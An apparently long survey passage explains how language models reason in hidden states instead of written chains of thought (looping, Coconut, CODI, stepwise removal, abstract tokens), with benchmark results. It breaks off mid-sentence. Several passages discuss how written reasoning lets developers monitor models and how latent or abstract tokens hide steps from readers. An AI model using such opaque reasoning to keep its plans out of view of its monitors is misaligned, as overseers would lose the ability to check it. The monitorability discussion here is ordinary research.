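# Latent and Recurrent-Depth Reasoning in Language Models as Alternatives to Written Chains of Thought

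## How a language model computes, and what written reasoning adds

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in its internal numerical states without writing out the steps. It can replace or supplement the written chain of thought, the intermediate text that most current reasoning models produce before they answer. Written reasoning is slow because the model generates it one piece at a time, and part of the text does no reasoning. In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point to words such as "so" and "the", which serve the grammar but don't contribute to the solution. However, people can read written reasoning, and developers search it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) ask developers to consider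 this use before they adopt latent reasoning designs.

### From text to numbers and back

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) investigated where arithmetic happens inside Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. The model had to answer problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 immediately, without writing out any steps.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, according to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), so 42, 20 and 15 are one token each. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits instead. The language model then looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table it learned in training.

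The embeddings go through a stack of layers, sometimes called blocks. At each position in the text, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms the information collected there. Each layer outputs a new vector for each position, called its hidden state at that layer, which the next layer takes as input. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass. A person cannot read a hidden state directly because its individual numbers have no straightforward correspondence to meanings (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *The Latent Space*).

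Mamidanna and colleagues disabled parts of a model to see which ones it needs for arithmetic. They replaced early hidden states with averages over many problems, so that each position kept its own number but lost all information about the others. On sums of three numbers, accuracy held up when they did this to the first 15 layers but fell sharply when they included the 16th. They then cut nearly all the attention links in the later layers. Performance stayed high with only the links into the last position at layers 16 and 17. When they converted the last position's hidden state at each layer into guesses at the answer, the right one began to appear regularly in the top three at around layer 24.

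The same stripped-down network also solved 94.4% of the A + B − C problems that the full model got right. In that network, no position before the last can combine two of the numbers, so none can hold the subtotal 62. This suggests that the model does not add 42 + 20 at one position and subtract 15 at a later one, as a person would on paper. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* attributes this kind of arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb, and the uneven error rates are consistent with that. Llama-3-8B answered 93.2% of A + B − C problems correctly but only 29.6% of A − B + C problems, though both take two operations. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 97.7% on the second form, so a lack of layers cannot explain Llama-3-8B's low score on it.

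After the final layer, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It samples one token from that distribution, in this case usually 47. The model then appends the token to the text and runs another forward pass to produce the next one.

The model reuses stored results from earlier positions, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. At each layer, attention uses two vectors for each position: a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on that position, and a value, which holds the information they draw. The model stores both in the KV cache. Each new token adds a key and a value at every layer, which is one reason long written reasoning takes a lot of computing resources.

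### Why the number of layers matters

Information in a language model moves from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but never down. A result that first appears at layer 20 of one position is available to later positions only from layer 21 upward, so their layers 1 to 20 have to work without it. The KV cache cannot return a result from a high layer to the bottom of the stack, but it does carry information derived from earlier hidden states to later positions. *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) therefore overstates the restriction a little when it says that hidden states pass up through the layers and not through time.

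Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, work out the consequence for tasks in which a model must keep track of something that changes. (The transformer is the layered, attention-based design described above.) Let s(t) be the state of affairs after the t-th piece of input, x(t), and let f be the rule that updates it:

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

The model must compute s(t−1) before s(t), so it has to compute s(t) in a higher layer. Each update moves the state to a higher layer again, and after enough updates there are no layers left.

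A result can also come too late to help with later words, even when the model has layers left. Mozer and colleagues describe a conversation about Fred, who takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Earlier work on Gemma 2 9B found that its lower layers hold a mixture of the two senses of "bank" and that only deeper layers settle on the river. The lower layers then process later words without access to that decision. After advising on footwear for a river bank, Gemini 2.5 Flash said it was highly likely that Fred would find a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often, but regard it as a symptom of the design.

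The limit does not apply to many tasks that look sequential. For example, a transformer can decide whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones without keeping a running tally. It can combine neighbouring digits in pairs at one layer, then combine those pairs at the next, covering 1,024 digits in ten layers. It can also look back at the original text, so it often does not need to maintain a state at all. The limit therefore applies to computations that cannot easily be regrouped in this way. Even where a shallow solution exists, training may fail to find it.

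Current models can do more without written reasoning than the arithmetic example might suggest. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, when not allowed to write any reasoning, solves 50% of problems that take a person about three minutes. It also estimates that the length of problem that models can solve half the time is doubling roughly every year, with a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days). In Subramani's tests, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering chained questions without written steps.

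### What writing the steps down adds

If the model writes before it answers, it might begin with "42 + 20 = 62". The embedding of the token 62 then enters the first layer on the next forward pass, so all 32 layers are available again for the subtraction. Korbak and colleagues base their case on the fact that, in a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through text. If the model writes 100 tokens, the longest chain of dependent computation can run through about 3,200 layer applications, compared with 32 for a direct answer.

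*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each written token as a kind of recurrent state. Li, Liu and colleagues formalize this idea in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

Written steps also let a model change course. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the text, where every later step can use it.

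A model may still not use what it has written. Mozer and colleagues asked the thinking version of Gemini 3 to pick a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The model chose 42 in its reasoning, but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The text may also omit information that affected the answer, because attention carries unwritten information from earlier positions to later ones. Korbak and colleagues claim only that a sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the text somewhere, and they acknowledge that the incriminating part of a plan might not appear there.

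Training makes the written steps useful. In bootstrapping, an early method, a model writes rationales for problems with known answers, and developers train it further on the rationales that led to correct answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* that this encourages the model to develop effective chains of thought of its own. In its pure form, reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, so the steps don't have to be complete or even legible.

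The main technical objection to written reasoning is that text carries little information. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many. These figures compare storage sizes and don't show how much of the hidden state a later step could use. Mozer and colleagues object for a different reason. They think a model should not need written sentences for small inferences, such as remembering which sense of "bank" is meant, and they call using them "a cop out", though they accept that a calculus problem may call for talking to oneself.

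### Three ways to do without the written steps

When a model samples a token, it reduces a hidden state to one item from its vocabulary. A designer can avoid that reduction by sending the hidden state itself onward, to either of two quite different places. Another option is to leave the flow of information unchanged and train the model to do without written reasoning steps.

Continuous thoughts go to the next position. The model takes the hidden state at the top of the stack and uses it as the next input, where the embedding of a sampled token would normally go. Zhu and colleagues express the difference as the removal of one operation. Leaving out the stored context, a written step is

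next token = Decode(Transform(current state))

and a latent step is

next thought = Transform(current thought)

Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought) works this way. In the arithmetic problem, a vector representing the subtotal could replace the written 62. Each continuous thought adds another full pass through the layers, so it extends the chain of serial steps much as a written token does. A related method feeds back a soft token, a weighted mixture of token embeddings, which stays closer to the model's vocabulary.

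Looping sends the hidden state back through the same layers at the same position before the model produces a token. Raschka's example, the open-weight model Nanbeige4.2-3B from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it a loop count of two and an effective depth of 44. The second pass reuses the weights of the first, so the model stores the layer weights of a 22-layer network but does about as much computation per token as a 44-layer one. Looping adds depth, but it does not pass the state from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. Each update to a changing state therefore still moves it to a higher layer, and looping only adds more layers for it to move through, so Mozer and colleagues hold that looping does not permit indefinite tracking of that state.

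In internalized chain of thought, developers start with a model that writes its steps and train it to give the answer without them. The model's hidden states still pass through the same number of layers, with no feedback. The serial computation previously done through written steps must now fit into the ordinary forward passes, unless the model learns a shortcut that makes it unnecessary.

| Method | What the model feeds back | Where it goes | What a reader can still see |
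|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts | The hidden state from the top of the stack | The input of the next token position | The answer and any ordinary text around the thoughts, which are themselves vectors |
| Looping | The hidden state from the end of the repeated layers | The start of the same layers, at the same position | Every token the model writes, including a chain of thought if there is one |
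| Internalized chain of thought | Nothing | Nowhere | The answer, without the steps that used to precede it |

Where the hidden state goes also affects training. Each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them in order even when the full training text is available. A looped model can process all the positions in a training text in parallel on each pass. Researchers classify the two designs differently. Chen and colleagues call continuous thoughts "horizontal" and looping "vertical", while Mozer and colleagues class Coconut as recurrent in both depth and step, because its hidden state moves both from the top layer to the bottom and on to the next position.

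A looped model can still write a chain of thought. It samples ordinary tokens, each of which returns to the bottom of the stack as text, and the loops add computation before each one. A model can therefore use both latent and written reasoning, though people often treated the two as exclusive in September 2026, after the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI has not confirmed the design. Raschka thinks it likely, but also points out that Astra is still a reasoning model that writes intermediate steps. Looping can change how much work a model does between one readable token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a formal measure of this work.

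## Training a model to skip the written steps

A model learns how to solve problems from written steps during training, and uses them to store intermediate results when it answers. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) proposed using written steps only for training and storing the intermediate results in the model's hidden states. They call this implicit chain of thought.

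### Copying a teacher's hidden states

The 2023 method uses three models, all based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first, the teacher, writes out its reasoning steps, producing a hidden state at every layer for every token. Deng and colleagues take one hidden state from each layer, starting with the bottom layer at the first token of the steps and moving to later tokens for higher layers. They then train a second model, the student, to produce the answer when these hidden states replace its own just after the question. Because the teacher will not be available at test time, they train a third model, the emulator, to predict the teacher's hidden states from the question alone. They then connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on correct answers.

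Word problems were difficult because their steps can be written in more than one order. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimizes its average error predicts a blend of the teacher's hidden states for the two orders, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator choose among several candidate states, each tied to a token the teacher might write at that point. With the smallest GPT-2, this raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 11.2% to 20.2%.

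Before the last stage of training, these choices translated into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards the words made no sense to a reader, but the accuracy of the larger GPT-2 Medium had risen from 9.4% to 21.9%. When the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on letting the hidden steps differ from the written ones.

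### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got better results with a single model. Take 12 × 34, with all numbers written backwards so that the lowest digit comes first. The written steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360), and the answer is "8 0 4". Training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model to write the full steps and then the answer.
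2. Delete tokens from the front of the steps, eight for each pass through the training data, and keep training on the rest. After the first deletion, the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer.
3. Reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, whenever another token goes. Its running estimates belong to the previous version of the task.
4. About 2% of the time, delete one or more extra tokens, which gives the model some early practice at the next stage.
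5. Carry on until no steps remain, then train the model to answer directly.

In symbols, let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the written steps and y the answer. At training step t, the model minimizes

−log P(y, z₍ₛ₊₁₎, …, zₘ | x), where s = ⌊8t/T⌋

and T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data. Once s reaches m, only the answer is left to predict.

The procedure is fragile. In tests on seven-digit multiplication, training failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass, and removing tokens from the end worked much worse than from the front. They suspect the model can spread early steps over all the positions of the question, whereas the last steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random seed, and one of them never recovered. Training also takes a lot of compute. The written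 steps for nine-digit multiplication take 246 tokens, so removing them takes about 31 passes through roughly 800,000 examples.

The results below include GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters and 12 layers.

| Task and model | Trained on answers only | 2023 method | Stepwise removal | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
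| 5 × 5 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 digits, GPT-2 Small | 0% | – | 95% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 digits, GPT-2 Small | 0% | – | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | – | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | – | 51% | 68% |

A model trained by gradually removing the written steps answers as fast as one that never learned any steps. On nine-digit multiplication, this is 11 times as fast as writing the steps out. The 2023 method runs at about 70% of the speed of direct answering because its emulator adds computation.

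Training a model to skip the written steps works less well on word problems. Mistral 7B recovered less than half of the accuracy that written steps add over direct answering, and Phi-3 recovered about 7%. Deng and colleagues point out that Mistral's 51% beats the 44% GPT-4 scored when it had to answer directly. However, they had fine-tuned Mistral on up to 378,000 similar problems, while GPT-4 got five examples in its prompt.

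Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model still carries out the steps. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal computation of a two-layer model that learned four-digit multiplication through stepwise removal and reached 100% accuracy. In the first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits and stores their products at various positions in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for each digit of the answer.

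The same two-layer design stayed below 1% accuracy when trained on answers alone, and so did a 12-layer version. These models learned the outer digits of the product but not the middle ones, which depend on many digit pairs at once. Bai and colleagues then added a training objective that made the two-layer model predict the running sum, and the model learned the task without any written steps. This suggests that two layers were enough and that the written steps helped by guiding training.

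*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can internalize the steps for parity (whether a set of k digits contains an odd number of ones) while learning from far fewer examples than direct training needs. Removing tokens in geometric chunks, instead of one at a time, cuts the number of training stages from about k to log₂ k. This speedup may not carry over to multiplication, where training failed when tokens were removed twice as fast.

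### Adding tokens that carry no words

Another way to give a model more computation is to put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer. Suppose the 32-layer model from the earlier arithmetic example gets 100 dots before it answers. Each dot adds a position with its own hidden states, and the model can attend to all of them when it answers. But the dots are fixed in advance, so nothing from the top layer at one dot returns to the bottom layer at the next. The dots therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but the longest chain of sequential computation is still 32 layers.

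In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with a special pause token inserted at random places, then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses after each question. They did not train it to predict the pauses. The model beat one trained without pauses on eight of nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 points higher on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

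Pauses helped much less when Goyal and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, and they worsened results on GSM8K. Adding dots to a model that had never trained with pauses gave no benefit.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses 3SUM, a task that suits extra width. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings in a single layer and look for a third that completes it in the next, and it can do this at all the dots in parallel. With 12 strings, a four-layer model scored 100% with dots and 66% without. On a simpler task with pairs, dots raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, close to the 95.1% achieved with written steps.

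To teach the model this method, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dotted examples with written solutions that listed the pair sums, each independent of the others. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed around 71% on a longer version of the task, no better than without dots. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either, which seriously limits the method because most written reasoning has that form.

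Some larger models no longer need such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, improved from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations when the researchers added dots, counting or the alphabet before the answer. Its score on adding a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death, rose from 54% to 72%. Kimi K2 also improved, but Qwen 3 480B barely did. The paper also cites tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

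The equations have to be solved in order, but this is consistent with the claim that dots add no depth, because the chains are short and DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of them without dots. Brauer and colleagues found that with dots, the intermediate values appear in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it.

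### Reasoning in an invented vocabulary

Abstract Chain-of-Thought replaces the written steps with new tokens that the model chooses. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds 64 tokens to a model's vocabulary and has the model produce a sequence of up to 128 of them before each response. The tokens start with random embeddings, so the model must first learn to use them.

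Training begins with a three-round warm-up. In the first half of each round, the model trains on a question, a written derivation, a string of abstract tokens and an answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the derivation but the answer can't, so the derivation can affect the answer only through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. These tokens are random in the first round, and the model generates them in later rounds. In the second half of each round, the model generates abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.

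Reinforcement learning follows the warm-up. The model makes several attempts at each question, a second language model scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Both stages matter. Without the warm-up, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, slightly below its score before any of this training.

With both stages, Qwen3-8B came close to a version that had learned to write its steps and also gone through reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens generated.

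| Benchmark | Written steps | Abstract tokens | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 92.6; 1,671 | 90.8; 144 | 11.6× |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 58.4; 496 | 60.8; 225 | 2.2× |
| HotpotQA (questions linking several facts) | 58.1; 735 | 58.8; 171 | 4.3× |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 51.5; 1,382 | 50.5; 174 | 7.9× |
| AIME'25 (harder competition maths) | 25.6; 9,343 | 24.4; 3,438 | 2.7× |

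Ramji and colleagues describe the largest saving as 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens, but these counts include the response. The model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so about 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens counted on AIME'25 must be ordinary text. It probably still does much of its working in that text, which people can read.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison with stepwise removal, which did not use it. Stepwise removal scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens. Abstract Chain-of-Thought scored 88.0% after the warm-up alone, so its lead on this model came from reinforcement learning. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Abstract Chain-of-Thought was already 1.6 points ahead after the warm-up.

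Abstract tokens are a borderline case of latent reasoning. The model samples each one and feeds it back as input, as it does with words, so they add depth, which pauses don't. A developer can print and store the tokens but can't read them like written reasoning, because a string such as "C AE F" has only the meaning the model learned for it in training. Even a full dictionary might not fully explain how the model reached its answer, since a choice among 64 tokens carries at most six bits, while the hidden states at the same positions can pass much more information to the answer through attention.

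It's not clear how much meaning the tokens have. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, which they take as evidence that the model had learned to compose them in order. But an unfamiliar order can evidently hurt a model even when the tokens carry no information about the problem. On one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks, scores were about 10 points lower with scrambled counting sequences than with ordered ones.

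### Shortcuts and the limit of depth

If training rewards only the final answer, the model may reach it without the intended steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a model can seem to link two facts because the names often appear together in its training data, and that in arithmetic it can rely on rules of thumb. Continuous thoughts don't remove the problem. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw training stall when their model could copy a candidate answer from the prompt.

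Models can take a long time to learn to carry out reasoning steps internally. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers learned to reason reliably over stored facts only when training continued far beyond overfitting. Even then, they could compare facts of an unfamiliar kind but not chain them together. For four-digit multiplication, the stored digit products are good evidence that the model isn't using a shortcut. We have no comparable evidence for the GSM8K results because Deng and colleagues left the study of their models' hidden states to future work.

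It is hard to tell from a failure alone whether a model has too few layers, because the training method may be at fault. In 2023, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small scored 10% on five-digit multiplication and the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium scored 96%. Deng and colleagues took this as a sign that the smaller model had too few layers, but a year later, training with stepwise removal brought it to 95%. GPT-2 Small failed to internalize all the steps of eleven-digit multiplication, which may also be a failure of training. When it kept some of the written steps, it exceeded 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

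Multiplication also suits internalization because the digit products don't depend on one another, so the model can compute them in parallel. The 246 written tokens therefore represent fewer than 246 sequential steps. The depth limit described earlier still applies to tasks such as tracking a changing state, where each step depends on the previous one.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on tasks such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and found that its written reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input. Under a fixed word limit, accuracy fell as the inputs got longer. Much of the text was unnecessary, since 200 words were enough for near-perfect accuracy at an input size of 101, but the number of words needed still grew with the input. Coconut and the related method CODI also learn from written steps, but their continuous thoughts add depth.

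## Continuous thoughts distilled from written reasoning

Continuous thoughts are difficult to train because an ordinary language model has never received its own hidden states as input, and nobody can write example thoughts for it to copy. Most training methods therefore start from written solutions and use them to guide the thoughts indirectly.

### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut. The model reads the question and then a special marker that opens a latent segment. A second marker closes the segment, and the model goes back to ordinary text. Let e(x) be the embedding of token x, and let hₜ be the hidden state at the top of the stack at position t. Then

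input at position t + 1 = hₜ, inside the latent segment

input at position t + 1 = e(xₜ₊₁), everywhere else

The first thought is the hidden state at the opening marker. The model's final normalization layer rescales each hidden state, which keeps the values from growing too large to serve as input.

The model doesn't predict words inside the segment, so it can't end the segment by writing a stop token. Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier trained to decide when to stop and a fixed number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they used a fixed number.

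To train the thoughts, they adapted the stepwise removal of Deng and colleagues, but put thoughts in the place of the deleted text. Consider a problem in which two televisions cost $650 each and the buyer gets 25% off the total. With two thoughts for each deleted step, training goes through these stages:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 650 × 2 = 1300; 1300 × 25/100 = 325; 1300 − 325 = 975; answer 975 |
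| 1 | two thoughts; 1300 × 25/100 = 325; 1300 − 325 = 975; answer 975 |
| 2 | four thoughts; 1300 − 325 = 975; answer 975 |
| 3 | six thoughts; answer 975 |

Let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the written steps, y the answer and u₁, u₂ and so on the thoughts. At stage k, the model minimizes

−log P(y, zₖ₊₁, …, zₘ | x, u₁, …, u₂ₖ)

The loss covers only the text that remains. At stage 1, this text begins with 1300, so training favours thoughts that make 1300 available to later positions. Training doesn't require the thoughts to encode the deleted line "650 × 2 = 1300", and Hao and colleagues point out that the model may find a better representation of the step than the written one. Problems with more than three steps still have some text left after stage 3, which a last stage deletes without adding thoughts.

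### Why the thoughts slow down training

A model can train on a written solution in a single forward pass, but it has to compute continuous thoughts one at a time and recompute them whenever training updates the weights. A training example with n thoughts takes n + 1 forward passes, one for each thought and one for the remaining text, so Coconut's six thoughts take seven passes. These passes have to run in sequence, even with a KV cache.

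Training also has to send an error signal backwards along the same chain. If that signal comes only from the answer, it passes through at least six steps before reaching the first of six thoughts. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn in *CODI* that this could make longer chains hard to train.

### Where Coconut wins and loses

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2 on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and ProntoQA. The puzzles use invented words so that the model can't rely on memorized facts. In a ProsQA problem, the model might read that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, along with many irrelevant statements. It then has to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. ProntoQA has similar true-or-false questions with fewer distracting branches. Each cell below gives the accuracy and the average number of tokens generated, counting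 thoughts as tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5%; 2.2 | 93.8%; 3.0 | 76.7%; 8.2 |
| Written steps | 42.9%; 25.0 | 98.8%; 92.5 | 77.5%; 49.4 |
| Stepwise removal | 30.0%; 2.2 | 99.8%; 3.0 | 98.2%; 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1%; 8.2 | 99.8%; 9.0 | 97.0%; 14.2 |
| Coconut's stages with pause tokens | 24.1%; 2.2 | 100.0%; 3.0 | 96.6%; 8.2 |
| Coconut's stages with nothing added | 21.6%; 2.3 | 99.9%; 3.0 | 95.5%; 8.2 |
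| Coconut without the stages | 14.4%; 8.2 | 52.4%; 9.0 | 76.1%; 14.2 |

On GSM8K, Coconut doubles the accuracy of direct answering but scores almost nine points below written steps. On ProsQA, it beats written steps by almost 20 points. However, a model trained through the same stages without continuous thoughts does nearly as well on ProsQA, so most of the gain comes from gradually deleting the written steps during training. Hao and colleagues accept that a lack of computation may not be what limits models on these puzzles. They also think a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, but Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same apparent search pattern in a model that used pause tokens.

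Results on GSM8K are better evidence that the continuous thoughts themselves help. With the same training stages, accuracy was 10 points higher with continuous thoughts than with pause tokens. It was only four points higher than with stepwise removal, which deletes the written reasoning in smaller pieces.

Increasing Coconut from one thought per step to two improved accuracy on GSM8K, but with three, the training loss spiked when the stage changed and accuracy dropped slightly. Larger models gained less than GPT-2. With one thought per step, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.0% to 31.7% and Llama 3 8B from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that these models have already had so much training on text that switching to continuous thoughts is harder. They also trained the Llama models for far fewer passes through the data than GPT-2, which may account for part of the difference.

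### One model as teacher and student

Shen and colleagues blame Coconut's losses on GSM8K on its training stages. If the model forgets something or learns it incompletely at one stage, the error carries over to the next. Their method, CODI, has no stages and trains a single model on two tasks at once. The model writes out the steps and the answer as the teacher, and produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer as the student.

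Both tasks put the words "The answer is:" before the answer. CODI compares the model's hidden states at the colon in the two tasks and trains the student to match the teacher:

alignment loss = (1/L) Σₗ |hₗ(teacher) − hₗ(student)|

Here L is the number of layers and hₗ is the hidden state at layer l. Training holds the teacher's hidden states fixed in this term, so the term changes only the student's. The full objective adds the usual losses for the teacher's text and the student's answer. Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the model predicts the answer from that position, where attention has already gathered the needed information from the steps. With this choice, they don't have to decide which continuous thought represents which written step.

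The researchers left the last written step out of the teacher's text. In the television problem, a teacher that has just written "1300 − 325 = 975" can copy 975 into the answer, so its hidden states at the colon may contain little about how to calculate it. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without the alignment loss, accuracy was 24.5%, even though the model could still write correct steps as the teacher. Learning to write steps therefore does little to improve the continuous thoughts unless training connects the two.

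With the alignment loss, GPT-2 came within half a point of the 44.1% it reached with written steps. Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6% with thoughts and 61.6% with written steps. Six thoughts and two markers replaced an average of 25 written tokens, a compression of 3.1 times. The saving is modest because the written solutions contain only equations. When Shen and colleagues trained on solutions in full sentences, the compression rose to 7.8 times, and GPT-2 scored 35.3% with thoughts and 34.8% with written steps. Stepwise removal scored only 3.2% on these longer solutions.

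CODI's accuracy peaked at six continuous thoughts. Shen and colleagues think that most GSM8K problems don't need more, and that longer sequences are harder to train. Another drawback is that CODI always produces the same thoughts for a given question. A model that writes its steps can make several different attempts and choose the most common answer, but CODI would need an added source of randomness to do this.

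### Giving each thought its own target

Neither CODI nor Coconut directly guides individual thoughts. To study the effects of this, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, gave Coconut more latent steps. Accuracy generally improved up to four steps, but with five, training sometimes collapsed and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed models, the thoughts had become nearly identical. When the researchers converted them into their most likely words, they found mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as + and −. These models may have represented the relevant quantities without the operations to perform on them.

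SIM-CoT prevents this by adding a second language model, the decoder, during training. The decoder sees only the k-th thought and has to write out the k-th step:

step loss = −Σₖ log P(zₖ | uₖ)

In the television problem, the first thought must contain enough information for the decoder to write "650 × 2 = 1300". Since the steps differ, the thoughts must also differ. Developers discard the decoder after training, so it doesn't slow down the finished model. On GPT-2, SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, about two points above the accuracy with written steps. CODI gained less, with increases of 0.6 points on GPT-2 and 1.5 to 3.4 points on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

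The smaller gains may not be reliable. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) ran CODI and SIM-CoT five times each on Llama 3.2 1B and found a difference of 0.9 points, whereas Wei and colleagues had reported 3.4.

KaVa takes its targets from the teacher's KV cache. Kuzina, Pioro and colleagues (2025), in *KaVa*, start from the observation that much of the cache for a written solution is redundant. If the solution has 60 tokens and the student has 24 thoughts, they keep 24 of the teacher's 60 key-value pairs in each attention head at each layer. The selection favours pairs that the answer attends to and pairs that differ from the others. The student then learns to produce similar keys and values:

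cache loss = (1/2n) (‖K(teacher) − K(student)‖ + ‖V(teacher) − V(student)‖)

Here n is the number of thoughts, and K and V are the keys and values. Each head selects pairs separately, so one thought may have to match pairs from several different words. This gives detailed guidance without requiring the solution to split neatly into steps.

KaVa adds this loss to CODI's. On Llama 3.2 1B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.4% to 56.5% with training on equations and from 50.7% to 55.7% with training on full sentences. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5 0.5B. With sentences, KaVa scored 44.4%, while CODI scored 20.2%, below the 31.5% for direct answers. Kuzina and colleagues ran that CODI baseline with most settings copied from the Llama model, so better settings might narrow the gap.

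MUX needs neither a decoder nor a cache. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, convert each written step into a single probability distribution over the vocabulary. They give the first token of the step a weight of 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, then scale the weights to add up to 1. Llama splits "650 × 2 = 1300" into six tokens, because 1300 becomes "130" and "0". The target for that step is 21% on 650, 19% on ×, 17% on 2, 16% on =, 14% on 130 and 13% on 0. The loss measures how far the thought's own distribution is from this target:

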